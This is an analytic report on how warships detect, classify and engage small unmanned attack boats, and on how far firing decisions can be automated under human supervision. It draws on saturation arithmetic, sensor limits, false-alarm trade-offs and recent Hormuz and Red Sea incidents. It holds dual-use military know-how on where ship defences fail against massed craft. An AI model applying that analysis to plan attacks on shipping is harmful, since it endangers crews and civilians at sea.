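# Human supervision of automated ship defence against mass attacks by small unmanned craft

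## Small unmanned craft, narrow seas and how a ship defends itself

Modern warships carry weapons that can detect an incoming object, predict its path and fire at it without further action by the crew. Navies developed these weapons to stop missiles. A commander switches the weapon on, and an operator watches it and can stop it. Over the past decade, ships have also faced attacks by small unmanned boats, which often come in numbers and together with aerial drones. These boats are far slower than missiles and much easier to mistake for something harmless. How far a crew can rely on a machine to pick them out of ordinary traffic and fire on them depends partly on engineering, but also on law, how people behave when they supervise machines, and how wars start.

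### The craft

Small unmanned craft, which specialists usually call uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), are steered by remote control or by their own software. *Uncrewed maritime vessels* (2024), a paper from Hybrid CoE, a European research centre on hybrid threats, distinguishes them from uncrewed vessels that travel underwater. Underwater vessels are a separate problem because finding and stopping them requires different sensors and weapons.

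Ukraine's boats are among the best documented. According to the naval analyst Sutton, the Magura V5 is 5.5 metres long, rises half a metre above the water, cruises at 22 knots and has a top speed of 42 knots (about 78 kilometres an hour). It carries 320 kilograms. The larger Sea Baby is 6 metres long in its original version and reaches 90 kilometres an hour, according to the defence publisher Janes, and its payload has grown from 850 kilograms to as much as 2,000. The typical craft is therefore about as long as a delivery van, lies very low in the water and can move as fast as a car on a country road.

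Most small unmanned craft are built to carry explosives to a target and detonate. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, defines this type as a boat under seven metres long that a person steers remotely and that makes a single trip. Some craft no longer fit that definition. Janes describes one Sea Baby with a machine gun and another with a rocket launcher, both presumably meant to return. A boat also doesn't need its own pilot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) describes a 2016 US Navy exercise in which one operator supervised thirteen boats as they worked together to identify, surround and harass another vessel.

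Explosive boats have no standard design, so a defender who has learned to recognise one by its outline may not recognise the next. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has attacked shipping in the Red Sea, have had such boats since at least 2018. Sutton finds three types, each with distinct variants, apparently built in small batches and perhaps in several workshops.

Unmanned boats can usefully be compared with three older threats. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, about fourteen times as much as a Magura at full speed. Cheap one-way aerial drones are slower than the missile and faster than the boats, but they usually carry much less explosive than the boats do. The crewed fast boat is the most similar threat. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have long used such boats to intercept and surround ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according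 to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. On radar, a crewed boat and an unmanned one of the same size may look identical. But a person on board can answer a radio call, be frightened by a warning shot or change their mind, and their death would be a serious matter for both governments. When nobody is on board, a commander loses much of the usual means of finding out whether a boat intends to attack.

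Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told Newsweek that Iran's naval forces can afford more unmanned vessels than crewed ones, and that dealing with them costs the other side a great deal (*Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*, 2026). An attacker who risks no sailors and little money can send several at a time.

### Confined waters

Confined waters are straits, harbour approaches and coastal seas where distances are short and civilian traffic is dense. A ship there lacks several advantages it can rely on in the open ocean.

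The first is warning. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, an article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes waters near land as cluttered and masked by terrain. Clutter is radar echoes from anything other than a target, such as waves, rain or a hillside. Masking means that a headland or an island stands between the sensor and the target. Ousborne was writing about aircraft and cruise missiles, and the difficulty is, if anything, greater with an object that rises half a metre above the waves.

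Distances are also short in narrow seas. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a ship in the middle there is within about 20 kilometres of either shore. A boat travelling at 42 knots covers that distance in a quarter of an hour. If the crew first notices the boat at 5 kilometres, they have just under four minutes before it reaches the ship.

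Fishing boats, ferries, tankers, yachts and jet skis also use these waters. Many are small, some are fast, and most have every right to pass close to a warship. A speedboat heading straight for a warship would be alarming in mid-ocean, but near a harbour mouth it is little evidence of an attack.

A ship in narrow seas also loses room to manoeuvre, which people outside navies tend to overlook. On the open sea, a captain who is unsure about a contact can turn away. This gains time and tests the contact, because a boat that turns to follow gives some evidence of its purpose. In a strait, shoals, coastlines and traffic lanes rule out many such turns.

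On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which, according to Newsweek, once carried around a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June failed to end the conflict. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports that month. By late November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though at a lower intensity than in the spring.

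Both sides have used small unmanned craft in this war. Crissy (2026), in *US deploys autonomous ‘suicide boats’ in combat for first time*, reported that the US used three of them to attack a naval facility at Bandar Abbas in July. On 29 November, US forces destroyed an Iranian unmanned craft that they suspected of laying mines.

### From first detection to last look

A ship goes through much the same steps to defend itself against any attacker, whether a boat or an aircraft. Naval officers call these steps the "detect to engage" sequence. *Introduction*, a textbook chapter for future officers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), opens with a scenario in which the reader is the officer in charge of a cruiser's weapons. It is two in the morning, the captain is elsewhere, and the United States has suspended diplomatic relations with a country some 300 nautical miles away. An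 alarm sounds, and the chapter follows a single aircraft from the first faint signal until it falls into the sea.

Detection happens when a sensor reports that something is there. An active sensor, such as radar, sends out energy and picks up the echo, while a passive sensor picks up what the other side transmits. Whatever the sensor reports is called a contact until someone knows what it is.

To *track* a contact, the ship repeatedly measures its bearing and distance, which give its course and speed. A computer uses these to predict where the contact will be next. Tracking has to continue without a break until the engagement ends, because a gun or missile is aimed at the predicted position.

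To *classify* an object is to decide what kind of thing it is, which for small boats mostly means looking at it. Mark Byfield of Chess Dynamics, a British maker of surveillance and fire-control systems, told European Security & Defence in 2024 that radar directs daylight and infrared cameras onto the object so that operators can judge whether it may be an unmanned boat "or … just a jet boat". Image software helps by picking out shapes that do not fit the normal pattern of traffic.

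*Identifying* a craft means establishing whose it is and what it is doing there. The textbook chapter treats this as part of classification, but at sea a craft can be correctly classified without being identified. "Small, fast, open boat" can describe a smuggler, a fisherman or an attacker. Military aircraft and ships can answer a coded electronic query known as identification friend or foe, but SIPRI points out that in practice this can positively identify only friends, since neither a fishing boat nor an attacking craft will reply.

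At the *decide* stage, a person or an automated system chooses whether to act. In the textbook example, the officer notices that the aircraft's radar has switched from searching to following one target. The officer treats this as a sign of hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot, and chooses to defend the ship. A small boat may give no comparable signal, and the officer may have to judge its intent from only its course, speed and silence.

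An *engagement* is the use of a weapon or other countermeasure against one contact. The computer works out where weapon and target will meet, the officer releases the weapon, and it fires.

During assessment, the sensors stay on the target to establish whether the shot worked. The defence can then turn to the next contact, unless the shot failed and the crew has to try again with less time than before.

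Detection, tracking and aiming have been automatic for decades, and classification is becoming automatic too. When there are several contacts, software also ranks them. SIPRI found that air defence systems do this using parameters set in advance, and that short-range systems generally put the most imminent threat first. The remaining step is deciding whether to fire. A person can decide for each contact, can watch the machine decide and step in, or can decide beforehand by switching on automatic fire for a limited place and time.

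The human decision depends on automated steps that come before it. By the time the officer in the textbook has anything to think about, equipment has already compared the incoming signal with a stored library, assigned it a type and drawn a symbol on a screen. The officer's decision is based on that symbol, so if the earlier steps went wrong, a careful choice may only confirm the error. This is one reason why later arguments about "a person in the loop" are so often about what that person could actually know.

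### The layers of defence, and why the innermost came first

A ship defends itself in layers, which give it several chances to stop an attacker as it approaches. At the longest distances it relies on aircraft and long-range missiles, either its own or those of nearby ships. Shorter-range missiles and larger guns form the next layer. The last is the close-in weapon system, typically a fast-firing gun with its own radar and computer, which covers the final few kilometres. Jamming and other electronic measures work alongside all of these and may stop an attacker without destroying it. The warships that protected shipping in the Red Sea from late 2023 used many of these defences against Houthi drones, from carrier-based fighters to 30-millimetre guns.

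Automation went furthest in the inner layer of a ship's defences, because people have hardly any time to think there, whereas the outer layers give them time. SIPRI traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed during the Second World War, and considers that the operating principle has not changed since. Navies moved towards guns that could also fire by themselves mainly because of anti-ship missiles, especially after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles in 1967. By 1980 the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper were in service.

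A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds. In that time a person can perhaps press a button to stop a machine that is about to do something plainly wrong, but cannot study a contact, ask a colleague and then give an order. Navies publish little about how they use close-in weapons, but because time is so short, SIPRI assumes that these weapons normally fire on their own unless an operator intervenes. Systems that protect armoured vehicles against rockets fired from close by have even less time. SIPRI looked at 17 of them, and all are designed to carry out the whole engagement without a human, because a human could neither authorise nor supervise the shot.

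Navies have used full automation more sparingly at longer ranges. SIPRI reports that crews on ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for managing sensors and weapons together, reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

This worked partly because of the missile's speed and partly because a missile is hard to confuse with anything harmless. According to SIPRI, air defence computers identify threats by trajectory and velocity: whether an object is coming closer, whether its path will meet the ship and how fast it is moving. Almost nothing civilian flies low over the sea towards a warship at nearly the speed of sound, so these simple tests work well against missiles. But a water taxi bound for the quay behind the warship would meet the first two tests as well as an attacking craft does, and its speed could be close to the attacker's.

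*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems and their operators, notes that close-in weapons on warships can already engage small surface craft as well as air targets. According to SIPRI, the ship's version of the Phalanx can defend against fast attack craft, while the land version engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong target is greater on land than at sea. That assumption is sensible for the open ocean but looks much weaker in a strait full of fishing boats, where the risk is more like that on land.

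A boat leaves the crew more time than a missile does. At 42 knots it needs well over two minutes to cover the 3 kilometres that a missile crosses in ten seconds, and two minutes is enough for a look through a camera, a call on the radio and probably a warning. The old case for letting the machine fire by itself is therefore fairly weak against a single boat. It gets stronger with each additional boat, and with each aerial drone that arrives overhead in the same two minutes, because the crew has to divide its attention among them, with the fishing boats still in the area.

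Nearly everyone accepts a computer that tracks forty contacts at once, but not one that chooses when a country goes to war. People disagree about who should decide that a contact is an attacker, who should give the order to fire, and whether a single order may cover one boat, a group of them or everything that enters an area during the next ten minutes. Which of these decisions must stay with a person when many craft come at once?

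## Saturation: when more craft arrive than a defence can handle

In a saturation attack, more craft arrive than the defence can deal with in the time available. How many craft that takes depends on the ship. A patrol vessel with one gun may be unable to stop eight boats, while a destroyer with helicopters overhead may stop them all with time to spare. Applying this definition requires knowing how many craft came and over how long, and public accounts of fighting at sea rarely give both.

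A swarm is a group of craft that coordinate with one another, for instance by choosing routes around a target that keep them out of each other's way. Coordination makes saturation easier because the craft can time their movements to arrive together. But a ship may be able to handle a swarm of four and still be saturated by forty uncoordinated craft. Officials and journalists tend to call any large group of boats a swarm, even without evidence that the boats were coordinating.

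A large total also doesn't amount to saturation. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve aerial drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles in the region. The ship was away for twelve months, so it shot down about one drone or missile every three weeks on average. Several may well have come on the same night, but the total can't be used to tell. A yearly total is useful for working out how fast a navy is using up its ammunition, which is a separate and serious problem.

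Surprise can defeat a ship that has plenty of capacity to defend itself. In October 2000 a small boat full of explosives got close to the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and blew up, killing 17 sailors and injuring 39, according to Ocean News' *The Future Is Now*. One boat cannot saturate a destroyer's defences. The crew had weapons that could have stopped it but did not know in time that they needed them, so more or faster guns would have made no difference.

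### The arithmetic

A simple formula gives the number of craft that a defence can deal with:

capacity = number of weapons × (time available ÷ time per engagement)

The time available divided by the time per engagement must be rounded down before multiplying, because a weapon that is still engaging a craft when time runs out has not stopped that craft. The time available starts when the crew notices the craft and ends when stopping them would no longer help. The time per engagement includes turning the weapon towards one craft, aiming, firing and checking the result.

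The numbers in this example are invented. Eight small unmanned craft approach a ship at 40 knots, which is 20.6 metres a second. The crew notices them at 6 kilometres and must stop them before they come within 1 kilometre. The craft take 243 seconds, or about four minutes, to cover the 5,000 metres in between. The ship has two weapons, and each takes 15 seconds to engage one craft. Dividing 243 by 15 gives 16.2, so each weapon can complete 16 engagements and the two together can complete 32.

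Eight craft are a quarter of that, so on these numbers the attack comes nowhere near saturating the defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cross the same 5 kilometres in less than 17 seconds, which leaves each weapon time for only one engagement, and a third missile would get through. Because the same ship can handle 32 boats but only 2 missiles, much of the old case for automatic fire does not apply to boats.

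The figure of 32 depends on several assumptions. The assumption that all eight craft arrive together makes the ship's task harder than it might be. If they came at even intervals over an hour, they would be seven or eight minutes apart, and the crew would never have to face two at once. The other assumptions, that every shot works, that both weapons can reach every craft, and that neither weapon runs out of ammunition, are all too favourable to the ship.

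Suppose that one shot in two fails. Each craft then takes two engagements on average, and average capacity falls from 32 to 16. With 32 shots, the ship has only about a 57 per cent chance of stopping all the craft in an attack by 16. The chance is about 99 per cent for ten craft and about 99.9 per cent for the eight in the example. A captain who wants to be nearly certain should therefore count on stopping about ten craft, less than a third of the number that the formula first gave. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that failures are independent. If heavy rain is obscuring the view of the camera that both weapons depend on, the failures will come in a row.

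If the crew notices the craft at 3 kilometres instead of 6, the available time falls by three-fifths, because the final kilometre doesn't count and the usable distance shrinks from 5 kilometres to 2.

| Crew notices the craft at | Time available | Capacity if every shot works | Average if one shot in two fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 243 seconds | 32 | 16 |
| 4 km | 146 seconds | 18 | 9 |
| 3 km | 97 seconds | 12 | 6 |
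| 2 km | 49 seconds | 6 | 3 |

So the ship can comfortably handle these eight boats at 6 kilometres, but at 2 kilometres they saturate its defence even if every shot succeeds. At 3 kilometres the outcome depends on how many shots fail. A crew that is slow to notice an attack has less capacity to meet it, so it can be hard to say afterwards whether surprise or saturation was to blame.

Aerial drones that arrive at the same time as the boats use the same capacity. If twelve arrive within those four minutes and each takes 15 seconds to engage, they use twelve of the 32 engagements. That leaves 20 for the boats if every shot works, but the margin shrinks quickly once some fail.

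The 15 seconds also cover only the weapon's time, so any time a person needs to decide about a craft is added to them.

### Boats against warships

Ukrainian unmanned boats sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* in a night attack off Crimea. The Atlas News' *US CENTCOM Reports Interception of Houthi Explosive Surface Drone* (2024) mentions this in passing as a swarm attack, but doesn't give the number of boats or the time over which they came. The boats may have saturated the ship's defences, or the crew may have detected them too late in the dark. An outsider can't tell which without knowing when the crew first saw the boats.

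The reported numbers of Houthi boats are small. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced its successes in the Red Sea in short daily statements. In one case, according to The Atlas News, US forces identified a single explosive boat heading towards the shipping lane and destroyed it with strikes, which set off large secondary explosions. Israel National News reported two other CENTCOM statements. One listed two boats in 24 hours, and the other listed five unmanned boats, the highest count, along with three aerial drones.

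None of these statements describes the boats as attacking together. Two boats destroyed in 24 hours could have arrived in the same minute or many hours apart, whereas the example covers only four minutes. Even if all five boats had come at once, a ship like the one in the example could have handled more. The statements also give the number of boats US forces destroyed, which may differ from the number the Houthis sent.

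The attack of 7 May 2026 looks much more like an attempt at saturation. According to CENTCOM (2026), Iran launched "multiple missiles, drones and small boats" at three American destroyers, the Truxtun, the Rafael Peralta and the Mason, as they passed through the Strait of Hormuz, but nothing American was hit. US officials told CBS News that fast attack boats came close enough that the warships opened fire to keep them away. They said that over several hours the ships used their five-inch guns and close-in weapons, sailors on deck used small-calibre guns, and aircraft helped. The officials thought this attack was fiercer and more sustained than one that two of the same ships had faced a few days before.

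Neither account gives the number of boats or describes them as unmanned. Iran's army did publish figures for the rest of the attack. Arab Times (2026) reported its claim to have launched eight cruise missiles and 24 explosive drones, and to have hit its targets with one missile and three drones. Both sides had reasons to present the day as a success, and their accounts of the damage cannot both be right. If the Iranian launch figures are correct, three well-armed ships with air support faced 32 missiles and drones over a period that American officials measured in hours. The same number arriving within four minutes would have been a very different problem. On the American account, the defence kept up with the mixed attack by using nearly everything it had, including people aiming guns by hand.

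A smaller fight three days earlier has a firmer count, though it is also disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told reporters that Apache and Seahawk helicopters had destroyed six Iranian small boats that were threatening commercial ships (TWZ, *U.S. AH-64 Apache, MH-60 Seahawk Helicopters Sink Six Iranian Boats*). Iran had also launched cruise missiles and aerial drones at the ships under escort (Ceder, 2026, *US and Iran exchange fire*). In terms of the formula, sending helicopters out to meet the boats adds both weapons and time, because the engagement begins earlier, while the boats are still far from the ship. Rudaw quotes an Iranian news agency's claim that the Americans had really hit two civilian cargo boats and killed five people, which nobody has independently confirmed.

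In late November 2026, US forces watched Iran's Revolutionary Guards launch a lone unmanned craft, and an aircraft destroyed it with a guided weapon before it had laid any mines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*. The Turkish paper dates the strike to 28 November, while Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, and most other outlets date it to the 29th. On 3 December an American aircraft destroyed a second mine-laying craft, which the Guards had launched from Iran's central coast, as Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*. Each time, American aircraft faced one boat that US forces had been watching from the start. The strikes demonstrate good surveillance but provide almost no evidence of how many boats the same defence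 could handle at once.

A few craft can be enough if nothing stops them. Three boats got through in the American attack on the naval base at Bandar Abbas in July, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). CENTCOM did not say how many boats set out or how the base defended itself. The target was also a port, which, unlike a ship, cannot turn away or speed up.

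The largest group of boats in any of these reports did not attack. On 10 May 2021, 13 Iranian fast boats approached the cruiser USS Monterey and several smaller American ships at high speed in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Fabey in *US Navy again accuses IRGCN of ‘unsafe' operations*. The ship in the example could handle more than twice as many. But that capacity is of little use when the crew has no right to shoot, and boats that come that close in peacetime leave very little time to respond if the next approach is an attack.

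In these fights, attackers have sent boats in groups and combined them with drones and missiles, and at least one warship has been lost to such a group. But nobody has published both the number of craft and the minutes they took to arrive for any of the fights, so it is hard to identify a defeat that saturation certainly caused. The argument that boats now come too fast for human decisions is therefore based more on arithmetic and exercises than on combat.

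### The fifteen merchant ships

In the second half of November 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 merchant ships trying to leave the Strait of Hormuz under American protection, leaving some disabled and adrift. The New York Times reported this on 2 December, and Political Wire's *Iran Strikes Ships and U.S. Drones in Hormuz* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* repeated it. The three reports are therefore a single source, which The Jerusalem Post traces to US officials.

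Other evidence is consistent with the report but does not confirm the number. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) found more reported attacks in October and November than in any other month of the war. Schuler cites an official shipping advisory of 3 December that listed three recent attacks, including one on the gas carrier *Glasgow*. Iran's claims from the same week that tankers were running into mines would be harder to believe, since Schuler found no independent support for them.

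The report is credible, but it is not about boats, and it gives no count of how many drones or missiles attacked any one ship. American forces were downing about a dozen Iranian drones a day over the strait, which comes to roughly 190 over the second half of November, or about a dozen for every ship hit. This ratio is rough because missiles did some of the damage and some of the downed drones may have been on reconnaissance. A dozen drones might strain a single destroyer if they arrived within two minutes, but not if they were spread over a day.

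Saturation is also an awkward idea to apply to an unarmed merchant ship, because even a single drone exceeds its capacity to defend itself. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses made a similar point to Newsweek when he said that unmanned vessels are useful against unarmed commercial ships, which probably lack effective defences against drones. Such a ship depends on the capacity of whichever escorts are close enough to help.

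CENTCOM has responded to the gloomier reporting by saying that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have passed through the strait under its protection in recent months. That can be true even though 15 ships were hit. The risk to each ship in late November was presumably higher than 15 divided by 4,000, or less than half a per cent, because the 15 hits happened in about two weeks while the 4,000 passages took months.

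### Ways of stopping many craft

The formula suits a gun because a gun engages one craft at a time. Other defences work differently, and they also differ in whether the crew can undo a mistake.

| Means | What limits the number of craft | Can the crew undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | One craft at a time for each gun; ammunition | No |
| Missiles | How many the ship carries and can guide at once | No |
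| Jamming | Can affect many craft at once, if they depend on radio or satellite signals | Mostly, by switching it off |
| Microwave devices | Can affect several craft in the beam at once | Not if the pulse destroys electronics |
| Lasers | One craft at a time, because the beam has to stay on it | Not if the beam burns through; dazzling a camera can be temporary |
| Barriers | No limit per minute, but they protect only a fixed place | Yes |
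| Guard boats | Roughly one craft for each guard boat | Yes, as long as they only block or follow |

Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Aegis Destroyers to Defeat Iranian Missile Drone Attacks* notes that guns are a cheaper choice than surface-to-air missiles against fast boats and slow drones. The saving matters more in a long campaign than in a single attack. Within one attack, seconds count, and a gun can engage fewer targets than its rate of fire suggests, because it takes time to check whether it hit one target and to find the next.

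Jamming and microwave devices can raise a defence's capacity by affecting several craft at once. If one engagement affects five craft, capacity is five times as large, and an attack that would overwhelm two guns might not overwhelm two transmitters. In practice the gain is uncertain, because a jammer does nothing to a craft that needs no outside signal, and the crew may find it hard to tell whether the jamming has worked. When the amphibious ship USS Boxer used a jammer against two Iranian aerial drones near the Strait of Hormuz in July 2019, American officials could not say for certain that both had gone down. Task & Purpose's *Marines may have bagged a second Iranian drone* reports the second only as a likely loss. A gun crew can usually see that a boat is burning, but a crew that has jammed one may have to keep watching it or shoot at it anyway, which uses up the time the jammer was supposed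 to save.

A defence that affects a whole area also affects other vessels in it. A jammer aimed at eight attackers may interrupt satellite navigation on a ferry behind them. In a crowded strait this is a hazard, though a much smaller one than a burst of gunfire. A microwave pulse strong enough to destroy an attacking boat's electronics could also leave a nearby fishing crew without a working engine or radio.

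Lasers appeal to navies mostly because they don't use up ammunition. Seapower, a naval magazine, reported in April 2026 that AV, an American manufacturer, had successfully demonstrated its LOCUST laser weapon aboard the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush. This is a step forward, but a laser's capacity against a mass attack depends mainly on how long the beam must stay on each target. If a laser and a gun each need 15 seconds per craft, they can engage craft at the same rate until the gun runs out of shells.

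A floating barrier requires no further decisions once it is in place, but a ship under way can't take one with it. The barrier stops an attacker and a lost yachtsman alike, does the yachtsman little harm, and works equally well however many boats arrive, unless one of them breaks it.

How much supervision a measure needs depends heavily on whether its effect can be undone. Someone can switch off a jammer that a machine has wrongly used on a fishing boat, but nobody can undo wrongly fired shots. A navy could therefore sensibly let software start jamming, or send out a guard boat, in situations where it would still want a person to decide about shooting. However, every second the crew spends on a milder measure leaves less time for a harsher one, and the formula does not account for measures that fail.

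### Guard boats on trial

Guard boats are the defence for which the US Navy has published the most about tests with groups of unmanned craft. In August 2014 its Office of Naval Research ran a two-week demonstration on the James River in Virginia with as many as 13 boats, some steering themselves and others under remote control. The boats began by escorting a valuable ship, then left it to surround a simulated enemy vessel when one appeared. A kit of sensors and software called CARACaS did the steering, and the Office said it would fit almost any boat. The Office also said that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire.

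The Ocean News account, written for the Office of Naval Research, reads like an announcement of a success. It contains no figures for failed interceptions or for how long the boats took to reach the intruder. The head of naval research, Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, said that boats like these could have stopped the attack on the Cole long before it reached the crew. That is possible, since guard boats can meet an unknown boat further out and see how it reacts. But the Cole's attackers came in one boat that seemed harmless, and somebody would still have had to decide to stop it.

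In 2016 the Office moved the trial to the lower Chesapeake Bay and changed the task from escorting a ship to guarding the approach to a harbour. According to The Engineer's *US Navy tests unmanned boat swarm*, rigid-hulled inflatable boats and some other small craft patrolled a large area of open water. When an unknown vessel came in, they approached and assessed it while keeping people on shore informed. The software had become better at dividing tasks among the boats and at classifying other vessels automatically. The Engineer does not say how many boats took part. SIPRI gives thirteen for the 2016 exercise, but the Navy published that number for 2014, so the two exercises may have been confused.

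Both trials show that unmanned boats can coordinate against a single intruder. The 2014 demonstration had up to 13 defenders and one attacker, the reverse of a saturation attack. It did not show how the guard boats would respond to as many intruders as defenders, or more, or how the one supervising sailor would handle requests for permission to fire from several boats in the same minute.

Campbell (2018), in *Enabling tactical autonomy for unmanned surface vehicles in defensive swarm engagements*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a group of unmanned boats defending a ship against a group of fast attack craft. He treated the fight as a differential game, in which each side keeps adjusting its course in response to the others. He first worked out the best possible moves for each side, then found that software on the simulated boats came close to them. The software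 could also adapt to the number of boats on either side and to the attackers' positions and apparent speeds. The simulation included only the ship, its defenders and the attackers, so it did not test whether the defenders might mistake another vessel, such as a fishing boat, for an attacker.

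## Telling an attacker from a fishing boat: false alarms and misses

The ship in the running example has time for 32 engagements before eight small unmanned craft reach it, assuming the crew already knows which boats are attacking. If those eight are among 40 contacts, and the other 32 are fishing boats, water taxis and yachts, the ship still has plenty of capacity to stop the attackers, but it also has enough to sink most of the harmless boats by mistake.

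### Four questions about each contact

To identify a threat, a crew has to answer four separate questions: is something there, what is it, is it hostile, and is anyone on board?

Answering one of these questions may not help much with the others. A steady radar echo shows only that something is there. A good picture may establish that a boat is unmanned, but a harbour authority's survey craft is unmanned too, and no sensor measures a boat's purpose. Knowing what a boat is can even mislead a crew about whether it is hostile. The Houthis have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks, according to *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of how to detect disguised unmanned boats.

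Whether anyone is on board decides how grave a mistake is.

| | Nobody on board | People on board |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The crew destroys a weapon | The crew kills people who were attacking it |
| Harmless | The crew destroys someone's property | The crew kills civilians |

False-alarm statistics count mistakenly sinking an uncrewed survey craft and mistakenly sinking a boat with five fishermen aboard as equal errors. In the first case, the navy owes the owner an apology and a replacement. In the second, it has killed five people, and their government may treat the sinking as an attack. Some military rules also depend on whether the target is a person or an object.

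Unfortunately, sensors are worst at determining whether anyone is aboard. An infrared camera can detect body heat at short range, but not through a wheelhouse wall, and the crew of a boat with an empty deck may be asleep below. Reifschneider, citing earlier accounts, notes that boats in the Red Sea attacks have carried dummies, which can make them look like crewed fishing craft. A gunner who has heard of this may also mistake a real fisherman for a dummy. Because nobody can look for people aboard until the boat is fairly close, the ship's crew may have to decide whether it is hostile without knowing whether it is empty.

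### What each sensor contributes

Ships detect objects mainly by radar, which works day and night. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a review of ship sensors, compares two common kinds. S-band radar uses longer waves and copes better with rain and fog, but it resolves small objects poorly. X-band radar shows finer detail but suffers more from bad weather. Even X-band typically separates objects only if they are half a degree to one degree apart. At 5 kilometres, one degree is 87 metres, so two boats running side by side can appear as one contact.

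A low boat's radar echo may be no stronger than the clutter from the waves around it. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026), a paper on detection software, says that finding weak targets in strong clutter is still a fundamental challenge. It also explains that some researchers train software on recordings of empty sea because these are much easier to collect than labelled echoes from boats. This software learns what waves look like and reports whatever doesn't fit, so it can detect an object but can't identify it.

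For a closer look, ordinary cameras give the most detail, but they lose it in rain, haze, darkness and glare. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night, but their pictures are coarser, and heavy rain or a warm background can spoil them.

A small boat may fill only a few pixels of an infrared picture. Liu and colleagues give 640 pixels as a typical picture width. If the camera covers ten degrees of the horizon, a figure assumed here for illustration, the picture is about 875 metres wide at a range of 5 kilometres, and each pixel covers 1.4 metres. A boat the size of the Magura V5 is then four pixels long when seen from the side, and the half metre of it above the water is less than one pixel high. Liu and colleagues find that detection software confuses such small shapes with waves, wakes, structures on the shore and bright reflections. Zooming in on one boat helps a great deal,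 but it leaves the other 39 out of the picture.

Crews can also use the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's name, position, course and speed. It is compulsory for passenger ships and for vessels of more than 300 gross tons, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study of false positions in these broadcasts. AIS mainly helps a crew rule out contacts, such as a ferry whose broadcast matches a radar contact. A missing broadcast is odd for a tanker, but it doesn't help the crew judge the small boats they are worried about, because it is normal for a small boat to broadcast nothing.

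### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A false alarm is a harmless contact that the defence classes as a threat. A miss is an attacker that the defence classes as harmless or doesn't detect. Software that sorts contacts usually scores each one on how much it resembles an attacker, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the software flags a contact. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless boats.

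The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is general. They describe one classifier at three thresholds, applied to the 40 contacts.

| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Harmless boats flagged | Average misses (8 attackers) | Average false alarms (32 harmless boats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| High | 80% | 1% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Better sensors or software can reduce both false alarms and misses. Moving the threshold for classifying a boat as an attacker reduces one but increases the other, so setting it means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. An engineer can calculate how many false alarms are added for each miss avoided, but the choice also depends on who is in the boats and how many people are on the ship.

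Radar engineers often start by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) describes a detector whose threshold is set to allow two false alarms per thousand samples of empty sea. At that rate, a radar that examines 10,000 patches of sea in each sweep would produce about 20 false detections per sweep. Tracking removes most of them because a wave, unlike a boat, rarely follows a predicted track. The detector's test data came from a single radar on the Canadian coast in November 1993, so the same threshold might give quite different results in a warm, crowded strait.

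At the middle threshold, the classifier flags an average of 7.6 attackers and 1.6 harmless boats, so 17 per cent of its 9.2 flags are wrong. If its errors are independent of one another, it flags all eight attackers in only 66 per cent of such attacks, and at least one harmless boat in 81 per cent. A crew that fired at every flagged contact would therefore hit a harmless boat in about four attacks out of five. The false alarms would take up only about 24 seconds of weapon time, so this problem would not show up in the capacity formula.

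### Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Suppose the same classifier is given 1,000 contacts, one of which is an attacker. This is closer to an ordinary week near a busy port, where there are usually no attackers at all. The classifier has a 95 per cent chance of flagging the attacker, and it also flags about 50 of the 999 harmless boats, or 5 per cent. Of roughly 51 flags, 98 per cent are false alarms.

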